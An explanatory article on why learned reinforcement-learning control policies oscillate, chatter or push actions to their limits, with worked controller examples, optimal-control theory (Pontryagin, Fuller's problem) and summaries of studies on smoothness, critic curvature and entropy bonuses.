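# Oscillation and instability in decisions made by learned control policies

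## What does it mean for a learned policy to oscillate?

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, or agent, by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, such as a sensor reading or a market price, takes an action, and receives a numerical reward. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and today it is usually a neural network. The return is the total reward over one run of the task (an episode), and training adjusts the policy to maximize it. A policy with a high return can still act erratically. It may reverse its action at every step when a steady action would work, use only the largest and smallest actions available, or keep the system it controls swinging around its target. The word "oscillation" covers all three behaviors, though their causes and consequences differ.

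Researchers mostly train policies in a simulator, a program that imitates the real system, so that a bad early policy cannot break anything. Deployment is the move to the real system, which never quite matches the simulator. Two training algorithms are common. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, and limits how far each update moves the policy. Soft actor-critic (SAC) trains a second network, the critic, to predict the return that follows each action, and shifts the policy towards the actions with the highest predictions. It also adds a bonus for random choices to keep the agent exploring. Both algorithms produce policies that draw their actions from a probability distribution. In *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) used the mean action after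 training instead of sampling, so that any jitter they measured did not come from random draws.

### A controller in one line

Suppose a controller has to remove an error e, the gap between where something is and where it should be. It observes e and applies the correction a = k·e, where the gain k is a fixed number. Subtracting the correction leaves an error of (1 − k)e, so every step multiplies the error by the same factor, 1 − k.

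| Gain k | Factor 1 − k | Errors, starting from 1 | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1, 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 | slow approach, no swings |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | solved in one step |
| 1.8 | −0.8 | 1, −0.8, 0.64, −0.51 | shrinking swings |
| 2 | −1 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | endless swings |
| 2.2 | −1.2 | 1, −1.2, 1.44, −1.73 | growing swings |

The error shrinks to zero exactly when the factor is between −1 and 1, which means the gain k is between 0 and 2. After twenty steps, the error is about 0.01 at k = 1.8 and about 38 at k = 2.2. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Designing Control Systems* (2011), an introductory engineering lecture, derives the same rule for a robot that adjusts its speed ten times a second to stop at a set distance from a wall. At the gain corresponding to k = 1, a robot one metre too far away moves at 10 metres per second for a tenth of a second and reaches the set distance in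 one step.

A controller without graded corrections might apply only +1 or −1, whichever has the same sign as the error. An error of 0.4 then triggers +1 and becomes −0.6. That triggers −1, which returns the error to 0.4, and the cycle repeats forever.

This is bang-bang control, which uses only the lowest and highest permitted actions. Chatter means rapid back-and-forth changes of action that the task does not call for, so whether this is also chatter depends on which other actions were available. If the hardware offers only +1 and −1, alternating is the best option, since the other choice would increase the error from 0.4 to 1.4. The alternation is chatter if the hardware accepts values in between, because an action of 0.4 would have eliminated the error. In *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) trained agents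 on almost exactly this task, with graded actions, no noise and no complicated dynamics. The ideal action equalled the error, but the agents tended to learn something close to the two-valued rule, and their actions oscillated as they tracked the goal.

Bang-bang control and chatter can also occur separately. With actions capped at 1 and an error of 5, the fastest way to eliminate the error is to take five consecutive actions of +1, which are all at the limit and never change sign. With k = 2 and an error of 0.1, the action alternates between 0.2 and −0.2 forever and stays well below the limit.

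A limit cycle is a path of the system over time that swings repeatedly without dying out or growing, whatever actions produced it. Both k = 2 and the two-valued rule give one by this definition. A stricter mathematical definition also requires that some other path approach the cycle. The two-valued rule meets this requirement, because a starting error of 3.4 also ends up alternating between 0.4 and −0.6, but k = 2 does not. *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (2023) defines a related term for trained controllers, the persistent periodic orbit, as a path that repeats forever while staying more than some chosen distance from the target. The alternation between 0.4 and −0.6 meets this definition for any distance below 0.4.

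In practice, oscillations rarely keep growing for long, because actuators have limits. With k = 2.2, actions capped at 1 in either direction, and an initial error of 0.1, the swings grow by a fifth at each step until the ninth, when the error reaches −0.52 and the controller's computed action exceeds the cap. From then on, the error alternates between 0.48 and −0.52. Someone who saw only these later steps could not tell that this bang-bang limit cycle began with an unstable linear controller.

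### A smooth policy and a stable system

Smoothness is a property of the policy, and a smooth policy gives similar actions in similar situations. The Lipschitz constant measures this as the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. For a = k·e with positive gain k, the constant is k, so two errors that differ by 0.1 produce actions that differ by 0.1k. The two-valued rule has no finite constant. Errors of 0.001 and −0.001 produce actions that differ by 2, a ratio of 1,000, and the ratio grows without limit as the two errors approach zero from opposite sides.

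Most policies observe many numbers and output several, so their sensitivity is described by a matrix. This matrix, the policy Jacobian, contains the rate at which each action component changes with each observation component. In the one-line example it has a single entry, k. Suppose the controller also reads a second sensor z, and training produces a = e + 50z. Its Jacobian is the row (1, 50), and its Lipschitz constant is about 50. If z stays at zero throughout the simulation, the controller behaves like k = 1, and nobody will notice its sensitivity to z. On real hardware z may fluctuate by 0.02, which changes the action by 1.

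This is why researchers distinguish temporal smoothness, where the action changes little from one time step to the next, from spatial smoothness, where it changes little when the observation shifts slightly in any direction. Ahn and colleagues express the action's rate of change as the policy's Jacobian multiplied by the observation's rate of change. In a noiseless simulator, the observation changes only as the system moves, so only the Jacobian's effect along that path matters. Sensor noise also shifts the observation in other directions, so a large Jacobian entry that had no effect in simulation now affects the action.

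A policy with a modest Lipschitz constant can still produce oscillating actions if the system is oscillating. At k = 2 the constant is 2, but when the error alternates between 1 and −1, the action jumps by 4 at every step. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2021) similarly object in *Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia* that smoothing the policy alone does not guarantee a smooth sequence of actions during execution.

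Stability is a property of the closed loop, meaning the policy together with the system it controls. The textbook *Control Theory, Second Edition* defines a stable system as one that tends to return to its resting point after something pushes it away. A policy's smoothness alone does not determine whether the loop is stable. If the system responds to each action with strength b, the next error is (1 − b·k)e; the table assumed b = 1. A gentle policy with k = 0.5 on a system with b = 5 gives a factor of −1.5, and the error grows by half at every step. A steep policy with k = 15 on a sluggish system with b = 0.1 gives −0.5, and the error halves at every step. A cap on k prevents this instability only if the designer knows b, and b can change after training, as it may on a power grid.

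Delay has a similar effect. When MIT OpenCourseWare's robot reads its distance one step late, it never settles with the gain that had previously removed the error in one step. An error of 1 becomes 0, −1, −1, 0, 1 and 1, and the cycle repeats every six steps. The gain that works fastest under the delay is a quarter of the old one, and the robot approaches much more slowly with it. The oscillation at the original gain comes from the delay in the loop, since the policy is as smooth as before.

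An unstable loop need not oscillate, either. At k = −0.1, the error grows by a tenth at each step and never changes sign. *Example When Local Optimal Policies Contain Unstable Control* (2022) describes drift in a learned policy. Training episodes have a fixed length, so a policy can collect high rewards by holding the system near the goal for that long, even if the loop's resting point is elsewhere. If the system runs for longer than an episode, it drifts towards that resting point.

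In *Learning Maximal Lyapunov Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Controllers*, Tariq, Barreau and Akhtar (2026) provide evidence on how often ordinary training produces a stable loop. They trained 48 policies to steer the orientation or position of a simulated rigid body. They point out that a policy trained for return may not hold the system at the goal, since the network may output a small non-zero action when the error is zero. They subtracted that offset and then applied the many-dimensional version of the rule for k. Near the goal, each step multiplies the error by a matrix, and the error dies out if the matrix's spectral radius, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is below 1. Thirty-nine policies passed. The nine failures included all six policies that SAC and a related algorithm, TD3, had produced for full three-dimensional motion. Before the correction, those six settled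 near the goal without reaching it, which could easily be mistaken for success on a plot of return. The test is a numerical estimate with a cut-off of 0.99, so a pass is good evidence of stability near the goal but not proof.

### Oscillation while the policy is still learning

So far we have assumed that the policy's parameters are fixed. A policy can also oscillate during training, as updates change its parameters. In the one-line example, training might move k from 0.9 to 1.1 and back to 0.95 without ever settling, even though a controller with any of these values would remove the error within a few steps. Training could also converge to k = 2, which gives a controller that keeps oscillating because the error changes sign at every step without shrinking.

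Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how fast a policy changes during learning. They studied agents that play Atari video games by predicting the return of each available action and taking the best. In a typical run, a single update changed the preferred action in about 10% of game situations. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a change of that size would take, the median guess was 1,000. Late in training, after scores had stopped moving, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of situations. Some of this churn is useful because it makes the agent try different actions, and performance often collapsed when the team removed both the churn and the deliberate random actions from the agent's behaviour. Chatter in a deployed controller does not have this benefit, and Chen and colleagues distinguish the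 oscillation they study, which occurs when a trained agent is executing its policy, from shaky exploration.

*Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses "chattering" to mean a learning process in which the parameters converge while the policy they imply keeps switching. This happens when the parameters settle on a boundary between regions that correspond to different policies. The term does not refer to a motor command that flips back and forth, though it is easy to read it that way.

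The two kinds of oscillation become connected when someone stops training and keeps a policy. Many software libraries return the last policy, according to *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), although it is not guaranteed to be the best of the run. *Moments Matter* (2026) describes sudden drops in return after slight changes to a policy's parameters. The one-line example has a similarly sudden change at k = 2, where raising k from 1.9 to 2.1 turns swings that die out into swings that grow.

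### What oscillation damages, and why the return can hide it

In machines, the harm from oscillation is mostly mechanical and electrical. Rapid reversals wear out actuators, waste energy and cause vibration that fatigues parts, as *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods* (2026) notes. Mysore and colleagues describe drone controllers whose oscillating signals overheated the motors. In *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2026) found that smoother policies for a building's heating and cooling cut equipment switching by 60%. People notice oscillation too. Chen and colleagues show a simulated car that keeps shifting between changing lanes and changing speed, which few passengers would tolerate for long. When the policy sets a price, customers may respond to the swings by changing their plans, which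 makes them part of the closed loop.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the problem gets little attention because researchers usually judge a policy by its return alone. In the one-line example, a controller that oscillates can earn the same return as one that doesn't. Suppose the error starts at 1 and the reward at each step is minus the size of the next error. Each step multiplies the error by 0.8 when k = 0.2 and by −0.8 when k = 1.8, so the errors have the same size at every step and both controllers earn a return of exactly −4. The first controller's action starts at 0.2 and shrinks towards zero, a total movement of 0.2. The second controller's action goes from 1.8 to −1.44 to 1.15 and also shrinks towards zero, but it moves 16.2 in total, 81 times as far. Training that maximises this return therefore doesn't favour the first controller over the second.

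## Why do trained agents push their actions to the limits?

On some tasks, the controller with the most abrupt actions earns the highest return. Suppose a cart is at rest on a frictionless track, one metre from its goal, and its motor can accelerate it by at most 1 metre per second squared in either direction. The fastest way to stop at the goal is to accelerate fully for one second and then brake fully for one second. At half power the trip takes 2.8 seconds instead of 2, because travel time is inversely proportional to the square root of the acceleration. An agent that loses reward for every second therefore does best by using only the extreme accelerations, +1 and −1, even though it switches between them just once.

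### How the cost of acting shapes the best action

Pontryagin's maximum principle, a central theorem of optimal control, extends this reasoning to many other systems. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) used it in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* to explain why trained agents so often choose actions at the limits. They considered systems whose state s changes at the rate f(s) + g(s)·a, where f is the motion without control, g is how strongly the action pushes the state, and the action a lies between −1 and 1. The motion may depend on the state in complicated ways, but it is linear in the action. The controller maximises the total over time of r(s) − c(a), the reward for being in a state minus the penalty for acting.

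The principle uses a quantity p, the costate, which measures how much the remaining total would rise if the state shifted slightly. At every moment, the best action maximises the Hamiltonian:

H = r(s) − c(a) + p·(f(s) + g(s)·a)

Only two terms contain the action. With σ written for p·g(s), the best action is the one that maximises σa − c(a). Engineers call σ the switching function, and it measures the future benefit of pushing a little harder in the positive direction. The answer then depends on the cost c:

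| σ | No action cost | Cost equal to the action's size | Cost equal to its square |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −0.4 | −1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With no penalty on the action, σa is a straight line in a, so it is highest at one of the limits. The best action is +1 when σ is positive and −1 when it is negative, and a change in σ from 0.01 to −0.01 flips the action from one limit to the other. If the penalty is the action's absolute size, as with fuel use, acting is worthwhile only when σ is above 1 or below −1. The result is bang-off-bang control, which uses full power or none. A squared penalty is very small for small actions, and σa − a² peaks at a = σ/2. The best action then varies in proportion to σ and reaches its limit only when σ is at least 2 in size.

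The principle narrows the choice of actions but doesn't give the switching times, since finding p means solving equations along the whole path. *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC* (Shamass, 2026) shows how much the timing matters, using a version of the cart problem with a penalty of 1 per step and at most 200 steps. SAC squeezes its output into the permitted range with a function that flattens near the limits, which weakens the learning signal there. Ordinary SAC still averaged a return of −31.6, against −30.3 for a hand-built bang-bang controller. When Shamass added a term that restored the weakened signal, 99% of actions came within a tenth of a limit, and the return fell to −195.5. Although the cart was almost always at full power, it rarely reached the goal because it did not switch at the right time.

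Ordinary SAC made only 32% of its actions that extreme, yet lost little return. This is because capping the cart's acceleration at 0.9 makes a trip from rest to rest take only 5% longer. Extreme actions can therefore be optimal but earn little more return than slightly gentler ones.

### Infinitely many switches in a finite time

The rule for free actions doesn't determine the action when σ is exactly zero. If σ only passes through zero, the action switches at that moment. If σ stays at zero for a while, the path contains a singular arc, and another condition has to determine the action. Since σ is constant there, all its derivatives are also zero, and differentiating it repeatedly eventually produces an equation that contains the action.

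Fuller's problem shows what can happen near such an arc. It uses the same cart, but the controller minimises the total squared distance from the goal over time instead of the travel time. *Finsler and sub-Finsler geodesics with chattering* (Lokutsievskiy and Zelikin, 2025) gives the exact solution. The cart comes to rest at the goal in a finite time, but its action switches between +1 and −1 infinitely many times before then. Each interval between switches is about 24% as long as the one before. If one interval lasts a second, the next ones last 0.24, 0.06 and 0.014 seconds, and the whole sequence takes 1.32 seconds.

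Mathematicians call this chattering, but it differs from chatter in learned policies because Fuller's problem requires every one of these switches. The singular arc at the end, where the cart rests at the goal with zero action, causes the chattering. The second derivative of σ is minus the position, the third is minus the velocity, and the fourth is minus the action. The arc has order two because the action first appears in the fourth derivative. *Geometric Optimal Control and Applications to Aerospace* (2017) explains that a stretch of full power cannot connect directly to a singular arc of higher order, so the switches have to accumulate before it.

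A learned policy acts at fixed time steps, so it cannot switch infinitely often, but it can approximate an intermediate action by alternating between the limits. For example, spending 70% of the time at +1 and 30% at −1 gives an average of 0.4. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) proves that, when the motion is linear in the action, such switching can follow any path produced by graded actions as closely as desired, provided the time step is short enough. *Optimal multi-parameter control of trapped active matter* (2026) shows the same pattern in a physical system, where the best controls switch back and forth between extremes to produce an intermediate value.

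When the time step is fixed, switching between extreme actions only approximates an intermediate one, which is why the two-valued controller in the one-line example never settled at its target. But the simulated robots on which researchers usually test policies act 40 to 100 times a second, and their bodies move little between steps. On these tasks, a bang-bang policy may lose almost no return even if the ideal action is intermediate, so its high score is weak evidence that extreme actions were optimal.

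### Policies that can choose only the extremes

Seyde and colleagues tested how well agents perform using only extreme actions on eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated bodies. Two tasks involved swinging up a pole on a cart, one involved spinning an object with a finger, and the others required a cheetah, a dog, a humanoid, a quadruped and a two-legged walker to walk or run. Only two tasks, the humanoid task and one of the cart-and-pole tasks, penalized actions. For the other six, which had no such penalty, theory predicts bang-bang control.

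"Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?" (Seyde et al., 2021) trained agents with PPO, SAC, maximum a posteriori policy optimization (MPO) and DreamerV2. MPO fits the policy to actions that a critic rates highly, and DreamerV2 learns a model of the environment from images and trains the policy inside it. All four algorithms normally draw actions from a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve over a continuous range. The paper replaced the Gaussian with a Bernoulli distribution, which allows only the maximum or minimum action for each joint, and the network sets the probability of each.

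On most tasks the coin-flipping policies matched the ordinary ones, and some did better. On the cart-and-pole task that penalized actions, the coin-flipping policy balanced the pole but kept incurring penalties because it could not choose a small action. SAC did worse with coin flips on both cart-and-pole tasks, where its exploration bonus works on a different scale and the policy sometimes settled too early. DreamerV2 did poorly with coin flips on the finger task, where its Gaussian version already had some difficulty.

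The team also recorded the actions of trained MPO agents over 1,000 steps and sorted them into 11 bins per joint. On the finger, walker and quadruped tasks, the Gaussian policies mostly used the outermost bins, although they could use the whole range. On the cart-and-pole task with an action cost, the agent used extreme actions to swing the pole up and actions near zero to keep it balanced. A squared cost should produce roughly this pattern, because σ is large during the swing-up and small during balancing.

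The restricted policies might also have matched the scores because they explored better during training, which made up for being worse controllers. To test this, Seyde and colleagues trained new policies to imitate a finished Gaussian policy, which removed the need to discover a solution. One student could choose any action, while the other could choose only the extremes and learned from the teacher's actions after they were converted to the nearest limit. The restricted student did about as well on every task except the humanoid, so on the other tasks the teachers' intermediate actions mattered little to the return.

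In the team's simulations, which did not model wear, bang-bang policies were about as robust as Gaussian ones, although an engineer would expect bang-bang control to be fragile when sensors are poor or late. The two kinds performed similarly when trained on bodies with altered mass, shape, friction or damping. They also lost similar amounts of performance when, after training, the team delayed observations by six steps, added noise, made sensors freeze or drop out for five steps at a time, and cut the control rate to between a tenth and a quarter of its normal value. The team thinks this is because a heavy body smooths out rapid changes in force. The Gaussian walker and quadruped policies were largely bang-bang themselves, which weakens the comparison. However, policies that the team made smoother with penalties were only slightly more robust, which supports the original finding.

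### How extreme actions help an agent explore

Large actions carry an untrained agent further. In a test with a point moving on a plane and no reward, the bang-bang policy covered the largest area. Covering more area helps when rewards are sparse, meaning the agent receives nothing until it has nearly solved the task. On sparse versions of the cart-and-pole and walker tasks, all the policies ended with similar returns, but the bang-bang policy reached them sooner.

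The difference became much larger when Seyde and colleagues added a penalty of half the average squared action. The Gaussian and bang-off-bang policies learned to do almost nothing, and their returns settled at zero. Before an agent has found any reward, it can improve its return only by reducing the penalty, which is zero when it stands still. A bang-bang policy receives a penalty of exactly 0.5 per step whatever it does, so the penalty cannot train it to stand still, and it solved the tasks.

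The action distribution that suits the optimal policy can therefore be a poor one to learn with. The team trained policies to swing up a pendulum under each of the three costs and compared them with optimal policies computed separately. With no action cost, the bang-bang policy was both optimal and quick to learn. With the absolute cost, the optimal policy was bang-off-bang, but the Gaussian policy learned much faster than the bang-off-bang one, which chose zero too often to explore well. With the squared cost, the Gaussian policy earned more reward than the bang-bang one.

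Recent work partly confirms this account. Nooranbakht, Basiri Azad and Bödecker (2026), in *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)*, retrained bang-bang MPO on eight control tasks, most with seven random seeds. Bang-bang MPO had the highest average score of any method on both walker tasks, with 738 on the running task. But it scored well below their own method, which starts with three action levels per joint and grows to nine, on the cheetah (648 against 788) and a simulated fish (485 against 715). Bang-bang PPO was much weaker, with 258 on the walker running task. The methods differ in more than their action levels, so these gaps do not show how much finer actions help. A cleaner comparison, within their own method, supports the exploration argument. Starting with all nine levels instead of three lowered the quadruped's average score from 927 to 818 because two of the five runs failed.

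### Extremes that come from the training method

Agents trained on the same task can differ greatly in how often they take extreme actions, so optimality cannot be the whole explanation. In *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two methods were used to train a simulated humanoid to move through a maze. At the end of training, 0.7% of action components were above 95% of the limit with one method, and 92% were with the other.

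In *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced part of this variation to a detail of PPO. They trained a walking model with 80 muscles and found 89% of its muscle commands within 5% of a limit. The share was still 84% when they removed the randomness and kept only the mean action, so random exploration was not the main reason. A policy built on the Beta distribution, which is confined to the permitted range, put only 15% of its commands near a limit and achieved at least as high a return.

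The detail concerns the bonus for random choices, which PPO often includes and which rewards entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. A Gaussian has no limits, so the software has to squeeze or clip its samples into the permitted range. Many programs measure entropy before this step. Widening the Gaussian then always earns a larger bonus, even if the extra samples all end up at the limits, and nothing in the bonus stops the mean from drifting outwards. Measured after the squeeze, entropy falls when actions bunch up at a limit, so the bonus pulls the mean back towards the middle. He and colleagues compared the two versions and a third without any bonus:

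| Entropy bonus | Muscle commands near a limit | Return |
|---|---|---|
| measured before the squeeze | 71% | 13,829 |
| none | 30% | 16,011 |
| measured after the squeeze | 19% | 15,539 |

The version with the most extreme actions had the lowest return. On a second task, in which a simulated dog learns to stand, a direct penalty on the mean action cut the share of actions near a limit from 24% to 0.2%, while the return stayed about the same (464 without the penalty, 484 with it). Each figure comes from only three training runs, but the drop in extreme actions is far too large to be chance. On this task, at least, most of the extreme actions were unnecessary, as they were for the tracking agents of Mysore and colleagues. Noise and errors in the learned critic can also produce extreme actions.

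### A price that jumps between its limits

Bang-bang solutions also appear in economics. *Non-asymptotic near optimal algorithms for two sided matchings* (Vaze and Nair, 2022) studies a platform that matches customers with servers, such as passengers with drivers. Servers arrive at a fixed average rate and wait. Customers arrive less often when the price is higher, and leave at once if no server is free. The platform wants a high average price and few idle servers. In the paper's numerical example, servers arrive at a rate of 2, the price p ranges from 1 to 2, and customers arrive at a rate of 3.5 − p. The pool of waiting servers therefore tends to grow at the highest price, when customers arrive at a rate of 1.5, and to shrink at the lowest, when they arrive at a rate of 2.5.

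The paper's theorem gives the optimal rule for a slightly simplified objective. Under this rule, the platform charges the maximum price when the number of waiting servers is below a threshold and the minimum price when it is above. At the threshold, it charges a single price that may lie between the two.

The proof depends on demand being linear in the price, which makes the average customer rate depend only on the average price. That customer rate must also equal the fixed rate at which servers find customers plus the rate at which customers leave unserved. The platform can therefore raise its average price only by running out of servers less often. The best way to do this without keeping many servers idle is to push the number of servers back towards the threshold as hard as possible from both sides.

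The simplification matters because it averages the price over time instead of over paying customers. Suppose the price is 2 half the time and 1 the other half, with servers always free. The average over time is 1.5, but three customers pay 2 for every five who pay 1, so the average customer pays only 1.375. At a constant price of 1.5, every customer pays 1.5. The simplified objective leaves out this loss from varying the price.

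Vaze and Nair checked that the best threshold for the simplified objective is also nearly the best for the original one, but they compared only bang-bang rules. Solving the original objective numerically, with the rates above and a charge of 0.02 per waiting server, gives a rule in which the price falls gradually from 2 when two servers are waiting to 1 when about sixteen are. This rule earns about 1.22 per customer after the waiting charge, compared with 1.19 for the best threshold rule and 1.10 for the best constant price. Most of the gain over the best constant price comes from responding to the number of waiting servers, and jumping between the limits adds nothing.

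### Costs that the reward leaves out

An optimal policy is optimal only for the reward it was given. In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (2026), an agent learned to guide aircraft along a route. Its reward depended on the aircraft staying near the centreline and leaving at the right point. The reward did not penalise instructions, even though a pilot would have to carry out each one. The trained agent gave an instruction at almost every step, an average of 113 per flight, and kept alternating between left and right.

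Penalising the size of an action does not penalise switching itself. Holding the action at +1 and alternating between +1 and −1 incur the same penalty, whether it is based on the action's absolute value or its square. A penalty for switching has to depend on both the previous and current actions, so the agent also needs to observe its previous action. Seyde and colleagues added the previous action to the observation when they penalised changes.

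Even a tiny fixed penalty for each switch can greatly change the optimal control. A cart that reaches its goal in the shortest time switches once, so it incurs the penalty once. In Fuller's problem, the control that was optimal without the penalty switches infinitely often, so its total penalty would be infinite however small the penalty per switch. The best control then switches a finite number of times and allows a slightly larger squared distance from the goal.

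## Why do policies chatter when a steady action would do better?

In the tracking task that Mysore and colleagues built, the ideal action equals the error, so chatter could not have been the best strategy. Trained agents nevertheless learned a nearly two-valued rule. The network was capable of the ideal rule, since a TD3 agent with the same network learned something close to it when training also penalised uneven actions.

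The team suggests that oscillation learned early in training acts as a local optimum, a solution that small changes do not improve. They did not test this, but the one-line controller shows how it could happen. Suppose the action is tanh(K·e), where e is the error, K sets the steepness, and tanh is the function with which SAC keeps its actions between −1 and 1. Subtracting the action gives the next error. In the long run, the average size of the error depends on K as follows:

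| Steepness K | Average error |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.43 |
| 2.2 | 0.25 |
| 2 or less | 0 |

Reducing K from 20 to 5 improves the average error by only about 1%, which random variation in training can easily hide. The large gains come only after K has fallen much further. Training can stall on this plateau, even though every reduction in K helps a little.

### Where changes in the action come from

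The formula that Ahn and colleagues use, in which the policy Jacobian J multiplies the observation's rate of change, helps to sort the causes of chatter. Let s be the true state of the system and ε the sensor noise, so that the agent observes s + ε. The change in the action then has two parts:

da/dt = J·(ds/dt) + J·(dε/dt)

The earlier controller sets the action to a = e + 50z. If the true error e falls by 0.1 during a step while noise raises the reading of z by 0.02, the change in e lowers the action by 0.1 and the noise raises it by 1. The action therefore rises by 0.9 when it should have fallen slightly.

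A steep policy (one with a large Jacobian) amplifies both parts. Noisy sensors add to the noise part. A mismatch between the simulator and the real system changes the motion part, because the real system may move in directions that were rare in training, and training did not keep the Jacobian small in those directions. The equation does not explain why the state keeps moving, since that depends on the whole control loop.

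Ahn and colleagues added random errors to the observations of policies they had trained without noise. Their smoothness score rises with the size and frequency of variations in the action. For a simulated hopping robot trained with SAC, the score was 1.51 without noise. It rose to 2.20 when the errors were at most a tenth of each observation's usual spread, and to 2.50 when they were at most half. The return fell from 2,656 to 1,114 at the highest noise level. Noise makes chatter worse, but this policy was already far from smooth without it.

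Mysore and colleagues compared drone controllers in simulation and in real flight. One set of policies was trained with a penalty on changes in action between consecutive steps. Their smoothness score, on which higher values mean more chatter, was about 20 times as high in flight as in simulation. Neuroflight, an earlier learned controller with a carefully tuned reward, scored only a third higher in flight, but its score in simulation was already almost 60 times that of the penalised policies. Most of Neuroflight's chatter was therefore present in simulation, whereas nearly all the chatter of the penalised policies appeared only in flight. Real flight changes both the noise and the drone's motion, so this comparison cannot separate their effects.

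### How a flat value estimate makes a policy steep

SAC and TD3 train their policies toward actions with high critic values, so the policies become steep wherever the critic's highest-valued action changes quickly with the state. *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods* derives the rate of that change.

Write Q(s, a) for the critic's estimate of the return after action a in state s. At the best action a*, the slope of Q in the action direction is zero. A small change in the state tilts the surface, and the peak moves until the slope is zero again. For a single state variable and a single action, this gives

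da*/ds = −Q_sa / Q_aa

where Q_sa is how fast the slope changes with the state, and Q_aa is the curvature in the action direction, which is negative at a peak. With several variables, the same formula holds with matrices and gives the policy Jacobian. The division by the curvature means that the best action is very sensitive when the peak is nearly flat.

Suppose the correct estimate is −(b/2)·(a − s)², so that the best action equals s, and the critic has learned it with a small error of 0.1·s·a. The critic's preferred action is then (1 + 0.1/b)·s. The table shows what happens when s changes by 0.1:

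| Curvature b | Shift in the preferred action | Estimated value lost by keeping the old action |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.011 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 | 0.006 |

The critic's error is the same in both rows, but on the flatter surface the preferred action moves ten times as far for only about half the gain. *POISE* (2026) derives the general rule behind the last column: for small changes in the state, the loss is half the curvature times the square of the shift. Chatter can therefore make very little difference to the value the critic estimates. The algorithm still moves to the highest-valued action, because nothing in its objective rewards keeping the action steady when the gain from moving is negligible.

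This derivation requires the critic's value to have a proper peak inside the permitted range of actions. *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field* reports that ordinary critics had the required curvature in only 14% to 47% of the states that agents visited. It also says that policies in these environments rarely reach the limits of the range, which is hard to reconcile with the saturated policies that Seyde and colleagues and He and colleagues recorded. When the best action is at a limit, it stays there as the state changes, and may then jump to the opposite limit.

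The best evidence that the critic matters comes from *POISE*, which added a penalty based on the value loss above to the critic's training and left the rule for training the policy unchanged. Across six simulated tasks with TD3, the smoothness score fell by an average factor of 5.9. The return rose by 14% on one task, fell by 11% on another and did not clearly change on the other four. At least with TD3, then, much of the chatter came from the shape of the critic and was not needed for the return. This explanation does not carry over directly to PPO, which does not follow a critic's slope in the action direction. PPO policies also chatter, as the hopping robot in Ahn and colleagues' tests did even without noise.

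### Near-ties between separate actions

An agent that chooses from a short list of actions has no Jacobian, because its action either stays the same or jumps. Suppose it estimates the value of moving up at 5.00 and of moving down at 5.01. It moves down, but raising the first estimate or lowering the second by 0.02 would reverse the choice.

Chen and colleagues show this in the video game Pong. Their agent played well but often shook its paddle up and down for no reason. It used a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the return of each available action, and normally took the action with the highest estimate. While the ball is far away, the agent usually has time to correct a wrong move, so the true values of moving up and moving down are almost equal, and small errors in the estimates determine which one it picks.

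Chen and colleagues suspect that complex inputs and random variation in the data cause these errors. For SAC, they also suspect the bonus for random choices, which makes the policy less likely to strongly favor one action. They did not test these causes separately. A later section compares rules that can suppress such flips by keeping the previous action unless another is clearly better.

### Random choices left on after training

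Agents need some random actions to learn, but if they continue after training, they add changes that the learned policy did not call for. Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, measured this on a simulated quadcopter that had to fly to a point and hover. At each step, the agent chose one set of controller gains from a table that the designers had restricted to stabilising settings. The training reward included a penalty for every switch. The team then tested the trained agent with different amounts of random choice, using 40 ten-second flights for each:

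| Share of random choices | Average switches per flight | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| none | 26.8 | −1,873 |
| 10% | 206 | −1,914 |
| 30% | 515 | −2,143 |
| all | 987 | −2,353 |

Simple probability explains most of the increase. An isolated random choice usually causes two switches, one away from the preferred setting and one back. With 10% random choices, two consecutive steps both follow the learned policy 81% of the time, so random choices should cause a switch at about 190 of a flight's 1,000 steps. The policy's own switches bring the total to about 212, close to the measured 206.

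The switching barely affected the quadcopter. Its average peak pitch was 9.7 degrees with no random choices and 10.0 degrees with only random choices, and no flight became unsafe. Chatter between settings did not cause instability because every setting in the table stabilised the drone. The same amount of randomness in direct motor commands could have been much more harmful.

Randomness during training may make policies smoother. Mysore and colleagues found that SAC policies had smoothness scores about a fifth as high as TD3 policies (lower is smoother) on pendulum and lunar-landing tasks, with similar returns. They suggest that a random policy explores more of the possible actions and so learns a smoother rule. However, the two algorithms differ in other ways, and there was no such gap on a reaching task.

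### Acting more often

Mysore and colleagues also noticed that networks seemed more likely to learn uneven actions when they acted much faster than the system could respond. One reason is that a shorter action has less effect. An acceleration of 1 metre per second squared changes an object's speed by 0.067 metres per second over a fifteenth of a second, but by only 0.017 over a sixtieth. The difference in value between a good action and a bad one shrinks in a similar way, but the critic's errors may not, so raising the control rate produces more near-ties between actions.

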